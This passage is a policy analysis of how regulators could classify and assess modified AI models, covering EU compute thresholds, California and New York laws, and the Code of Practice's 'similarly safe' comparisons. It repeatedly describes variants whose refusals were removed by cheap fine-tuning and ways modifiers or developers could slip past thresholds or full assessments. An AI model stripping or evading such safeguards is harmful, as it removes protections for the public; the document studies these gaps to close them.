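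Hugging Face (2026) reports that its site had more than 2 million public models in 2025. A later report from the company, quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. People added another 180 to 210 a day during the first seven months of 2026. Spending one hour on each new Qwen derivative would require about 25 reviewers working eight hours a day, including weekends.

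Evaluators who relied on model documentation would often have little to read. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of the models on Hugging Face had a model card and that half of the cards were shorter than about 240 words. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites earlier research that ranked the site's documentation the poorest among the major platforms and found ethical information for fewer than 10% of its models.

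Han and Takahashi looked at what the cards of fine-tuned models document. They kept those that contained common terms for fine-tuning or safety, and had a language model judge whether each one documented four things:

| What the card documents | Four small bases (1,298 cards) | Llama 3.1 8B (2,322 cards) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 1,067 | 1,878 |
| Method | 1,060 | 2,085 |
| Training dataset | 362 | 815 |
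| Safety aims or measures | 147 | 324 |
| All four | 65 | 213 |

For the small base models, 13% of all derivatives had a card that passed the filter and documented the dataset, and 5% had one that passed and mentioned safety. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because nobody checked the cards that the filter removed, and the judge was a fairly small model. But a mention of safety isn't necessarily reassuring. One Llama variant has a safety note because its maker removed the model's refusals and said so on the card, while a Qwen variant fine-tuned on harmful data has no safety note.

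Despite these gaps, a regulator could sort most of the filtered cards by method, but only about 28% of those for the small bases by training data, and at most 11% by effect on safeguards, which is the most useful information.

Repeated modification makes this worse. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, 7% of downloads go to models at least two modifications away from the original. Someone who wants to classify a quantised copy of a fine-tuned merge needs a record of all three steps, and that record is incomplete if even one model card is missing.

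Defenders of classification can answer that most variants don't need a review. A rule that covers only variants of systemic-risk models would exclude the small models in the census. By the usual formula, a model with two billion parameters would need more than 800 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. This answer is good for weapons risks, where the concern is with the most capable models. It is much weaker for bad medical advice, which a small model can give as easily as a large one.

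### Who should do the work

Someone still has to assess the variants, even if the list is shorter. Williams and colleagues compare duties on the people who modify models with duties on the original developers. They also consider a lighter option, in which governments issue voluntary guidance and clarify how existing liability law applies.

Duties on modifiers would let a regulator act directly against the person who made a dangerous change. Even a simple registration requirement would show regulators who is modifying powerful models and why. But the rules would cover thousands of small companies and individuals. Some would give up on useful projects, others would ignore the law, and regulators would struggle to check them all. Many modifiers also know too little about the base model to recognise a risk they have introduced, especially if they can access it only through an API.

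Duties on original developers keep the number of regulated companies small. Williams and colleagues list several possibilities:

- testing how modifications could make the model more dangerous;
- leaving a safety margin for likely changes;
- screening customers and monitoring their fine-tuning;
- limiting how much fine-tuning is possible;
- prohibiting risky modifications in the licence.

Some developers already do some of this, but they can't screen, monitor or limit the use of downloaded copies of Base A. Before release, its developer could still test a copy with the refusals removed and set licence terms. Models fine-tuned from Base A may not keep those terms, however. Laufer and colleagues found that fine-tuned models tend to have more permissive licences than the models they were made from, sometimes in breach of the original terms.

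Rules aimed only at original developers also create a loophole. A company barred from fine-tuning on certain data could set up a subsidiary to do it. If the developer is liable for whatever its customers do, it may forbid fine-tuning or store and read far more of its customers' data.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for original developers and modifiers. They think any law that makes original developers manage their models' risks should also make them plan for modifications. They would add duties for modifiers later, if harms continue despite these measures. This order makes sense for harms that come in many small cases, such as deepfakes. It is harder to defend for biological weapons, where a regulator can't wait for a series of incidents before acting.

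If duties on modifiers become necessary, Williams and colleagues would limit them to people who modify an already regulated model. The duties would apply to modifiers who intentionally or knowingly altered the safeguards significantly, or who had other reasons to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the original developer, a large improvement on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute.

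A covered modifier would have to register and then show that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken effective measures to reduce the risk. It could, for example, show that the original developer's safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for a particular setting, still holds. Williams and colleagues suggest a possible exemption where the original developer has shown that the model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. One thorough test of the base model would then spare many modifiers from having to show that their own versions are safe.

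For Base A's family, the rule would cover whoever made the weakened-refusals variant and probably not the hobbyist with the quantised copy. It would cover the software company if the company knew that its model had become much better at breaking into computer systems. The rule's main weakness is that it rewards people for not testing. It would apply to the merge's maker if they knew that the model answered harmful requests, but it might not if they never checked, although the model is equally dangerous either way. Requiring a short refusal test from everyone who modifies a regulated model would take little effort and remove most of the advantage of not testing.

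Hacker and Holweg propose that developers test the base and modifiers test the variant, as part of what they call "federated compliance". Their classification of modifications determines how much each modifier must do. Those who make substantial modifications would evaluate the risks before release, in proportion to the change. Those who make minor ones would only need to review the likely consequences and keep records. Both sets of duties fall between the only two options under the current rules, the full duties of a provider and no duties at all. Small firms could use templates and established codes of conduct, but they would be just as liable for harm as large ones.

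The comparison only works if somebody still has the original model. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose a voluntary repository where developers can deposit their original models, and a voluntary register of modified ones. If a developer had not deposited its original model, courts would presume that a harmful output came from that model unless the developer showed otherwise. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that this presumption would probably need new legislation.

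The repository matters little for Base A, since anyone can keep a downloaded copy. It matters much more for closed models, which a developer can withdraw. Long chains of versions remain a problem, because finding the step that introduced a fault requires a copy of each one. The merge would need comparisons with both Base A and Base B, and a fault might come from combining them and appear in neither model alone.

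Liability is supposed to cover much of what regulators miss. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg want the AI Act and the directive to use the same definition of a substantial modification, so that a company doesn't have to work out its status twice. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to consumers' property or data, while national law deals with discrimination and defamation. In either case, a victim needs a defendant who can be found and can pay. A hospital group meets both conditions, but an anonymous account on Hugging Face may not.

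The platforms that host models could do some of this work. Hacker and Holweg would give them duties similar to those of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, while Williams and colleagues leave the question to further research. A hosting platform could require every uploader to name the parent model, the method and the training data. EU food law similarly requires businesses to be able to identify their suppliers and the businesses they supply. Providing this information would take an honest maker a few minutes and would fill many of the gaps that Han and Takahashi found. Makers could still lie, so detecting a concealed change would require testing the model.

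## Compute thresholds for when a modification makes a new model

A compute threshold avoids most of that testing. Whoever makes a variant adds up the computation spent on the change. If the total is above a set amount, the variant counts as a new model and its maker takes on a provider's duties. Otherwise, it still counts as the original model. This is a compromise between grouping all variants with their base model and judging each one separately. The EU has such a rule for modifications by outsiders, though not for an original provider's own later versions. California's legislature passed a different one in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

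### The legal test and its indicator

According to recital 97 of the AI Act, people may modify or fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify how much modification this takes. The European Commission answered this in paragraphs 60 to 71 of its July 2025 guidelines. It started from the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after an important change meant to alter its original performance, purpose or type. The Commission concluded that not every modification of a model should make the modifier a provider.

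The legal test is whether the modification significantly changes any one of the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The coding variant could meet the test if it had become much better at breaking into computer systems. The weakened-refusals variant can do little that Base A can't, so whether it meets the test depends on its systemic risk. The Commission treats safeguards as ways of reducing that risk, which suggests that removing them increases it, but the guidelines don't cover this case.

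Few of those who modify models could measure such changes reliably, so the Commission added an indicative criterion. Under this criterion, someone who modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Pacchiardi and colleagues had described two ways to judge a modified model, either comparing its behaviour with the original's or using proxies such as compute and data, and the Commission chose a proxy. The European Commission (2025) reported that the Pacchiardi study and five others informed the guidelines.

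The one-third threshold is only indicative, so a modifier could count as a provider below it or not count as one above it. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that ignores the threshold takes a risk.

### Why the threshold is a fraction

The reason for using a fraction follows from the formula for training compute. If a developer trains a model with P parameters on D tokens, and an outsider then updates all the weights on M more tokens, the comparison is:

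(6 × P × M) ÷ (6 × P × D) = M ÷ D

In full fine-tuning of a dense language model, the number of parameters cancels out, so an outsider crosses the one-third threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. If the threshold were a fixed amount of compute, a model with 70 billion parameters would reach it with a seventieth as many tokens as a model with one billion. Training on a trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger model and 6 × 10^21 for the smaller one. The European Commission wanted to treat models equally whatever their size, without discouraging people from modifying small ones.

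The fraction treats models differently depending on how much data their developers used. In the Commission's two worked examples described earlier, the model with 3.8 billion parameters reaches the threshold after 1.1 trillion more tokens, while the much smaller model with 600 million parameters reaches it only after 12 trillion. This makes some sense, because a given amount of new text is a smaller addition to a model that has already seen more.

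The choice of one third is harder to justify. The Commission expects a change of that size to be significant, but offers no experiment or calculation showing why a quarter or a half would be worse. Williams and colleagues had already listed arbitrariness as a drawback of any compute threshold.

### How far a typical fine-tune falls below the line

Consider a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens:

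| Step | Calculation | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| One-third line | 6.3 × 10^24 ÷ 3 | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 | 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP |

The fine-tune uses 500,000 times less compute than the threshold. At an illustrative price of $1 per 10^18 operations, the fine-tune would cost about $4 and a modification at the threshold about $2.1 million. LoRA would use roughly a third less compute than full fine-tuning, because the training software doesn't have to calculate corrections for the frozen weights.

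For Base A, the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The compute used for the coding variant is below this by a factor of more than 300, for the medical variant by 50,000, and for the weakened-refusals variant by 5 million. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". It expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute.

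When a modification uses an amount of compute close to the threshold, the rules for counting compute could determine whether the result counts as a new model. An estimate of training compute may be off by 30%, so the threshold for the model with 70 billion parameters could reasonably be anywhere from about 1.5 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

The guidelines also contain two definitions of training compute. For models without systemic risk, training compute includes only the computation that directly contributes to updating the weights. The definition used to decide whether a model poses systemic risk also includes the compute used to generate private training data, even data the developer later discards. If a company generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines don't make clear which definition applies when an outsider modifies a systemic-risk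 model. The choice could matter a great deal for reinforcement learning, in which a model may produce many attempts for each update to its weights.

They also don't explain how to treat repeated modifications. An outsider might modify a model in three rounds, each using a fifth of the original compute. The total of three-fifths is above the one-third threshold, but no single round is. The sensible reading would be to count all the compute added since the outsider obtained the model, because otherwise anyone could avoid the threshold by releasing intermediate versions.

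### When the original compute is unknown

Sometimes the original developer hasn't disclosed how much compute it used. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) for a base model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a third of 10^23) for other general-purpose models.

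These fallback values are effectively set as if the base were the smallest model in its class, so they can be far stricter than the normal rule. The model with 70 billion parameters falls below the systemic-risk threshold. If its original training compute is known, an outsider can train it on 5 trillion more tokens before reaching the modification threshold. If not, the limit is about 80 billion tokens, some 63 times less. For a systemic-risk model that took 10^27 FLOP to train, the fallback is a hundred times lower than the normal modification threshold.

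People who modify a model are therefore more likely to acquire duties if the original developer keeps its training compute secret, although they have no control over that decision. They can often solve the problem by estimating the compute from the number of parameters and training tokens. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, so only the number of training tokens may be missing. Customers who fine-tune a closed model through an API may know neither figure.

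### What a modifier has to do

A modifier below the compute threshold normally has none of a provider's duties. The duties of a modifier above it depend on whether the base model is a systemic-risk model. If it is not, the duties cover only the modification. The modifier must document what it changed, including any new sources of training data, and its copyright policy and public data summary need to cover only the data it added. A modifier outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A modifier that releases its model under a qualifying open-source licence needs neither the technical documentation nor the representative, but it still needs the copyright policy and the data summary.

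This limit is reasonable. If the hospital group trained an open model on trillions of tokens of medical text, it could describe that text but not the pre-training data, which it had never seen.

If the base is a systemic-risk model, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties for the modified model. It must notify the Commission, estimate the compute to two significant figures, and describe how it made the estimate. The notice may be due before training ends, because the modifier can usually tell from its plans that it will cross the threshold. Like any provider, it can contest the classification, for instance by showing that the modification made the model much narrower.

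Duties change abruptly at the threshold. An outsider who uses 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to modify Base A would normally have no duties, while one who uses 1.3 × 10^25 would have all of them. Williams and colleagues warned that modifiers could stop just below a compute threshold or restructure their training to need less compute. According to DLA Piper, the law firm that publishes *Technology's Legal Edge*, a new model created by crossing the threshold also does not inherit the later compliance deadline of August 2027 for models already on the EU market.

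### California's fixed threshold and cumulative count

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. According to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, the bill applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A fine-tuned version of one counted as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

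Smaller fine-tunes were "covered model derivatives", as were unmodified copies, copies changed by other means, and copies combined with other software. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) analyzes a June draft that did not yet have the $10 million condition. Under that draft, the label mattered because developers had to put reasonable safeguards in place before release to prevent both the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties. The developer was whoever did the initial training or fine-tuned a covered model with enough compute to cross the threshold. The draft explicitly counted removing safeguards as a post-training modification.

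If Base A had been large enough to fall under the bill, the weakened-refusals variant would have counted as its derivative, and Base A's developer would have had to plan for it. The EU guidelines have no equivalent category for variants that outsiders make with compute below the one-third threshold.

The $10 million condition would have raised the compute threshold as computing became cheaper. If 10^18 operations cost $1, then 10^26 operations cost $100 million and fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations costs $30 million, so the condition makes no difference. At 20 cents, the same fine-tuning costs $6 million, and a modifier would need more than 5 × 10^25 operations to exceed $10 million. A state agency could also have adopted a different definition for fine-tuned models from 2027.

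SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, has no separate threshold for modifications. It adds the compute used in the original training run to the compute used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, and the result is a frontier model if the total exceeds 10^26 operations. If a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and later adds 6 × 10^24, the total is 1.01 × 10^26, so an addition of about 6% makes it a frontier model. The same addition to a model trained with 10^27 operations doesn't change its status, because it was already over the threshold.

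The EU uses the one-third rule to measure the size of the change and a cumulative count to measure the size of the finished model, with fine-tuning counting toward its 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that Executive Order 14110, a US federal order from 2023, left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold of 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

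### New York's abandoned distillation clause

New York's RAISE Act originally covered some models that a threshold based only on training compute would have missed. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the version the governor signed in December 2025 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. At $1 per 10^18 operations, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the ordinary threshold. A student model could therefore count as a frontier model because of its teacher's abilities, even if it shared none of the teacher's weights.

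The current text no longer has this clause. The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the entire article. Its definition of a frontier model uses the same cumulative count as SB 53 and doesn't mention distillation. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A student distilled from a frontier model will then count as one only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

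For fine-tuned variants, New York follows California's rule on "substantially modified" versions and also lets large developers set their own criterion. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the two states require identical frameworks and use the same compute and revenue thresholds. But New York gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules and require further reporting. The office might use this power to define a substantial modification, which no California agency can currently do under SB 53.

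### How the fixed and relative lines diverge

The EU rule and SB 1047 give nearly the same answer for a base just above 10^26 FLOP, but they diverge as bases grow:

| Compute used for the base | EU line for a modification | SB 1047 line for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^24 | None, because the base is not covered |
| 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP (Base A) | 1.2 × 10^25 | None, because the base is not covered |
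| Just over 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |

For a base model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the EU threshold is eleven times SB 1047's. If a company used 10^26 FLOP to fine-tune such a model, SB 1047 would have treated the result as a new covered model, provided the work cost more than $10 million. Under the EU criterion, the company probably isn't a provider, because it has added only a tenth of the original compute. Training a model from scratch with the same 10^26 FLOP would have exceeded the EU's systemic-risk threshold tenfold.

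The EU could defend this result by pointing out that the base model already has a provider who must assess its risks, and that a tenth more training may not change the model much. The fixed threshold has the opposite weakness, in that it may eventually apply to routine updates as base models grow. For a base of 10^27, 3 × 10^25 is only 3%.

For systemic risk, a threshold of a third of the original model's training compute or a fixed amount, whichever is lower, seems better. The EU's existing fallback of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would be a suitable fixed amount, though it might be too low for the largest models. The fallback currently applies to outside developers who can't find out how much compute the original model used, but not to those who know the amount is very large.

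### The case for using compute

Compute is easy to check because a modifier can calculate it from the planned number of tokens or from hardware records, and a regulator can review the calculation without running the model. When the guidelines appeared, a Commission spokesperson told The Stack that the related criterion for general-purpose models was fairly straightforward and should be easy for companies to assess. The one-third test is also straightforward if the modifier knows how much compute was used to train the original model. A behavioural comparison, by contrast, requires access to both models and agreement on which tests to run.

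With a compute threshold, a modifier can also know its likely status before it starts. Under the text of California's SB 53 on AGORA, the state's Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how simple that question is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer when it recommends changes to the law's definitions. Compute does well on the first two but less well on verification, since outsiders can't inspect a company's hardware records and may not know how many tokens it used.

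The one-third rule also protects small developers, because hospitals and hobbyists can modify a model without asking a lawyer whether they have become AI providers. The rule will also already be in place if large modifications by outside developers become common.

A compute threshold suits some duties better than others. The European Commission argues that a modification above the threshold will have used a significant amount of data, which justifies requiring a copyright policy and a data summary. This is plausible, because compute rises with the number of tokens. But the threshold is high even for these duties. A company could fine-tune the model with 70 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of novels. If the original model's compute is known, this takes a fiftieth of the compute that would normally require a summary.

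### The case against using compute

Compute measures how much a model was trained but not what it learned. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and it is a worse proxy for safety. The GPT-4 experiment described earlier showed that fine-tuning can cheaply make a model act on harmful instructions.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. In Base A's family, the weakened-refusals variant used 100 times less compute than the medical variant and 15,000 times less than the coding variant. Any threshold low enough to include it would also include the other two. Most small businesses that fine-tune a model would then become providers, and the regulator would still have to work out which of their models were dangerous.

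Counting data instead of compute would make little difference. Williams and colleagues considered a threshold based on the amount of fine-tuning data and found that it would also miss small but risky fine-tunes. For full fine-tuning, a limit set as a percentage of the original data is mathematically the same as the EU's compute rule.

Defenders can reply that the threshold only assigns provider status and that other rules should deal with dangerous modifications. Base A's developer has to assess systemic risk, and it can foresee that someone will remove the refusals from a downloadable model. This is a good reply for systemic-risk bases, but it doesn't help with the 70-billion-parameter model, whose 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute is below the level that triggers the presumption of systemic risk. Unless the Commission designates that model or finds that it has high-impact capabilities,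 neither its developer nor an outside modifier has to assess systemic risk.

The rule is also less predictable than it appears, because the legal test is whether the change is significant, and the one-third figure is only an indicator. Given the fine-tuning results described earlier, DLA Piper thinks a modification could meet that test well below one-third. A cautious company may therefore want to test its variant even if it falls below the threshold. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (March 2026) still described the degree of change that creates a new general-purpose model as uncertain. Hacker and Holweg would reduce the problem by adding a review of likely consequences to the compute test, though this would make the test less simple.

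### Whether the thresholds have changed

The one-third criterion was still in place in May 2026, when the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offered only the July 2025 version. The AI Office has since added guidance by answering frequently asked questions. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, these answers explain that obligations may shift with the level of modification and with operational control over the resulting system.

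The Commission can amend or withdraw its guidelines when experience or technology requires it, so it could change the one-third figure without new legislation. Changing the 10^25 threshold, which is in the Act itself, requires a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that a review of compute thresholds was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. If the Commission raises the threshold to 10^26, the fallback for systemic-risk bases will automatically rise to 3.3 × 10^25, but the normal one-third line for a base of known compute will stay the same.

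## Using one tested version as evidence for another

An evaluator can ask, for one risk at a time, whether a new version is close enough to one that has already passed a full assessment. This doesn't require grouping models by base, modification or compute before testing. The coding variant might be close enough to Base A when the risk is biological weapons but not when it is cyberattacks. Chemicals regulators accept a similar inference, known as read-across, from a tested substance to a related one.

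The EU's rules for such comparisons are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that covers systemic-risk models. Following the Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will assume companies that follow it comply with the AI Act. Campos (2025) reported in *The EU Code of Practice* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had signed and that Meta had not.

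### Two meanings of "model"

Under the chapter's glossary, one model can have many versions, which may differ in their fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. Two versions can therefore have identical weights, for example if only one can search the web.

In risk assessment, "model" covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used ones. In a comparison between models, the word means a single version.

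Base A's developer therefore can't assess only the version it releases. If it keeps an internal copy that never learned to refuse, that copy is part of the model whose risk it must assess. But when the developer asks whether its new coding version resembles Base A, it has to compare that version with one particular version of Base A. If it could choose any version, it could choose the unprotected internal copy, and almost anything would look equally safe. The sensible reference is the version whose release the developer found acceptable, with the safeguards it had at the time.

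Legally, the developer's coding version remains the same model as Base A. The comparison only helps to decide how much new testing it needs.

### Safe reference models

The chapter calls the starting point of a comparison a "safe reference model". A version can be a safe reference for one risk and not for another. It must meet three conditions:

1. Its provider released it before the chapter appeared in July 2025, or has completed a full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent the AI Office a report.
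2. The company making the comparison knows enough about the reference's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

Because of the exception for older models, some reference models may never have been assessed to the Code's standard. The resulting risk is limited because a new version can't be materially more capable than its reference model, and models from before July 2025 are much weaker than the best current ones.

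The chapter presumes that a company knows enough about any model it developed itself, and about someone else's model if the company has the weights and all the other information a full assessment would need. The hospital group has Base A's weights but not the developer's training records, so it probably couldn't rely on this presumption.

### Similarly safe or safer versions

A new version counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three further conditions:

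1. The provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen. Connecting a model to laboratory equipment, for example, could open a new route to a biological weapon.
2. The version scores no higher than the reference on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The provider can disregard negligible differences, and small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
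3. The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to suspect an increase.

The benchmark condition couldn't work without some tolerance. If a new version is exactly as capable as Base A, it has roughly a 50% chance of scoring slightly higher on any one benchmark. Across ten independent benchmarks, the chance that it never scores higher is only about one in a thousand.

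Tolerance can also hide real gains. If both versions answer 60% of a 400-question benchmark correctly, each score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 400), or about 2.4 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points. At the usual 95% confidence level, the new version could still be up to 5.7 points better (1.645 × 3.5). With 4,000 questions and the same scores, this limit falls to 1.8 points. A developer that considers a three-point gain dangerous can therefore rule one out only with the longer benchmark.

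The European Commission requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for gaps in what the provider knows about the reference, but it doesn't specify how wide. A good margin would depend on how large a gain would matter for the risk in question, as in this example.

The chapter is also not entirely clear on whether a version that qualified as similar can become the reference for the next one. If it can, a provider could make five successive updates that each gain two points, treat each gain as minor, and end up with a version ten points above any that had a full assessment. The better reading is that it can't, because a reference released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and a version that qualified as similar has usually skipped parts of it.

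A reference can lose its status, for instance if an incident shows that its risks were greater than the provider thought. The provider then has six months to find another suitable reference or do all the work it had skipped. Until then, the version that relied on the old reference can stay on the market with its lighter assessment. Six months is a long time if the problem affects both versions, but if the provider has reasonable grounds to think that its case for the newer version no longer holds, it must reassess that version within a reasonable time.

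### What the provider can skip

The main savings are in outside testing and reporting:

| Duty | Normal rule | Similarly safe or safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by independent evaluators | Required for each systemic risk | Not required for the risks where it qualifies |
| Continuing access for independent evaluators | Free access to the most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for the risks where it qualifies |
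| Six-monthly report to the AI Office | Required for the provider's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if it qualifies for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required |

The provider still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and send the AI Office a first report that justifies the choice of reference and explains how the new version meets each condition. Duties on security and serious incidents also remain. Under METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, a company would run full assessments for any risk where the version doesn't qualify and could run lighter internal tests where it does. The chapter doesn't explicitly exempt internal tests, but it lets providers reuse earlier results that are still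 appropriate.

The exemption from outside testing can save a lot of work. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares developers' safety practices, nine outside groups and platforms tested OpenAI's GPT-5. The deepest access OpenAI gave was to a version without refusal training or filters, and the longest continuous access before release was two to three weeks. Google DeepMind gave outside testers three to five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the filters switched off. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so a full round of outside testing can take a month for each release.

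### Changes that require a new assessment

A version that was safe enough at release may not stay that way. Under Measure 7.6 of the chapter, a provider must update its report, after a full reassessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. The examples include:

- a condition that the provider had listed in advance as one that would invalidate its case;
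- a material change in capabilities, tendencies or what the model has access to, for example through further training, new tools or more computing time per answer;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- new evidence that the earlier tests were unreliable, or much better tests.

If the provider changes the model deliberately, it must finish the reassessment before releasing the change. New tools can trigger a reassessment even if the weights stay the same, whereas a rule based on training compute would not require one. Similarity also applies in both directions, so if the coding version is similar to Base A and somebody uses it in a serious attack, Base A's developer may have to reassess Base A as well.

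Providers also run lighter tests between full assessments, at points they choose and must justify. METR suggests running these tests whenever effective compute doubles, after each stage of post-training, and before giving the model new tools.

### The test applied to Base A's family

Suppose that Base A's developer has completed the full assessment and found every systemic risk acceptable. The hospital group and the hobbyist have no legal duty to compare their variants with Base A, because their modifications are far below the one-third compute threshold. An evaluator can still borrow the test:

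| Variant | Capability benchmarks | Known differences | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Biology scores may rise | New medical knowledge, and possibly weaker refusals | Similar for cyberattacks if refusals hold, but biological risk may need a full assessment |
| Coding | Scores for finding software flaws may rise | New programming skill | Similar for biological risk if refusals hold, but probably not for cyberattacks |
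| Quantised copy | The same or slightly lower | Rounded weights | Similar for every risk if refusals hold |
| Merge with Base B | Could exceed Base A's on some tasks | Skills from Base B, and answers to some harmful requests | Not similar |
| Weakened refusals | About the same | Trained not to refuse | Not similar if Base A's safety depended on refusals |

The weakened-refusals variant shows why similar benchmark scores aren't enough to use one version's test results as evidence for another. Suppose Base A answers 300 of 500 chemistry questions correctly and the variant answers 298. On a separate set of 200 harmful requests, Base A complies with 4 and the variant with 180. The variant meets the benchmark condition because it scores no higher than Base A in chemistry. Only the condition on known differences, which includes safeguards, can disqualify it.

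A badly designed benchmark might reveal the variant's missing safeguard by accident. If Base A refuses some of the chemistry questions, its score understates its knowledge, and the variant appears more capable. The European Commission wants test teams to find and fix refusals that lower capability estimates in this way. That is right for measuring capability, but it makes the test less likely to reveal a missing safeguard.

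The merge is harder to detect because its maker may not have noticed the harmful answers. The maker would also need to know another company's model, Base B, well enough to predict what the merge adds.

### Testing the worst case

Comparing versions one at a time doesn't work well for a downloadable model, because its developer never sees most of the variants. The developer can instead test a version that is as dangerous as a realistic attacker could make it. Testers take a copy of the most capable version without refusals or filters, give it suitable tools and plenty of computing time, and train it further if an attacker could do the same. They then measure how much it helps with each kind of attack. If this version falls short of the level the developer considers dangerous, ordinary variants should too.

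This sets an upper bound for the whole family if no foreseeable variant is more capable than the one the developer tested. The chapter doesn't use the term "upper bound", but it requires much of the work needed to establish one. Testers must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as the relevant attackers could, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider's report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

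An upper bound also helps show how much the loss of refusals matters. If Base A is too weak to cause a catastrophe even without refusals, the variant with weakened refusals adds little systemic risk and might qualify as similarly safe. If Base A's developer accepted the risk only because the model refuses harmful requests, the variant is clearly worse. The original decision was then also doubtful, because people can download Base A and weaken its refusals themselves.

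The weak point is the assumption that nobody will get more out of a model than the testers did. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because tools and techniques keep improving. This is a good reason not to treat any test result as permanent. A developer can allow for some improvement with a safety margin, but it should also repeat the test when better techniques appear.

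The method also becomes less useful as models improve. METR noted in August 2025 that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had, as a precaution, treated these models as possibly having reached their thresholds for biological risk. Once the worst-case version crosses such a threshold, the test can no longer show that the rest of the family is below it. Whether a version is acceptable then depends on its safeguards, which evaluators have to check separately.

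A worst-case test also doesn't cover every tendency. A version that readily helps with weapons may not be the one that gives the worst advice on drug doses or flatters its users most, so the medical variant would still need its own clinical tests.

### How developers treat updates and smaller models

Developers' own frameworks also compare new versions with tested ones, but they differ in what triggers a new assessment. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025, a later version needed another risk assessment if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. The April 2026 update requires one only if the company also believes the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. A large gain in translation, for example, would probably no longer trigger one.

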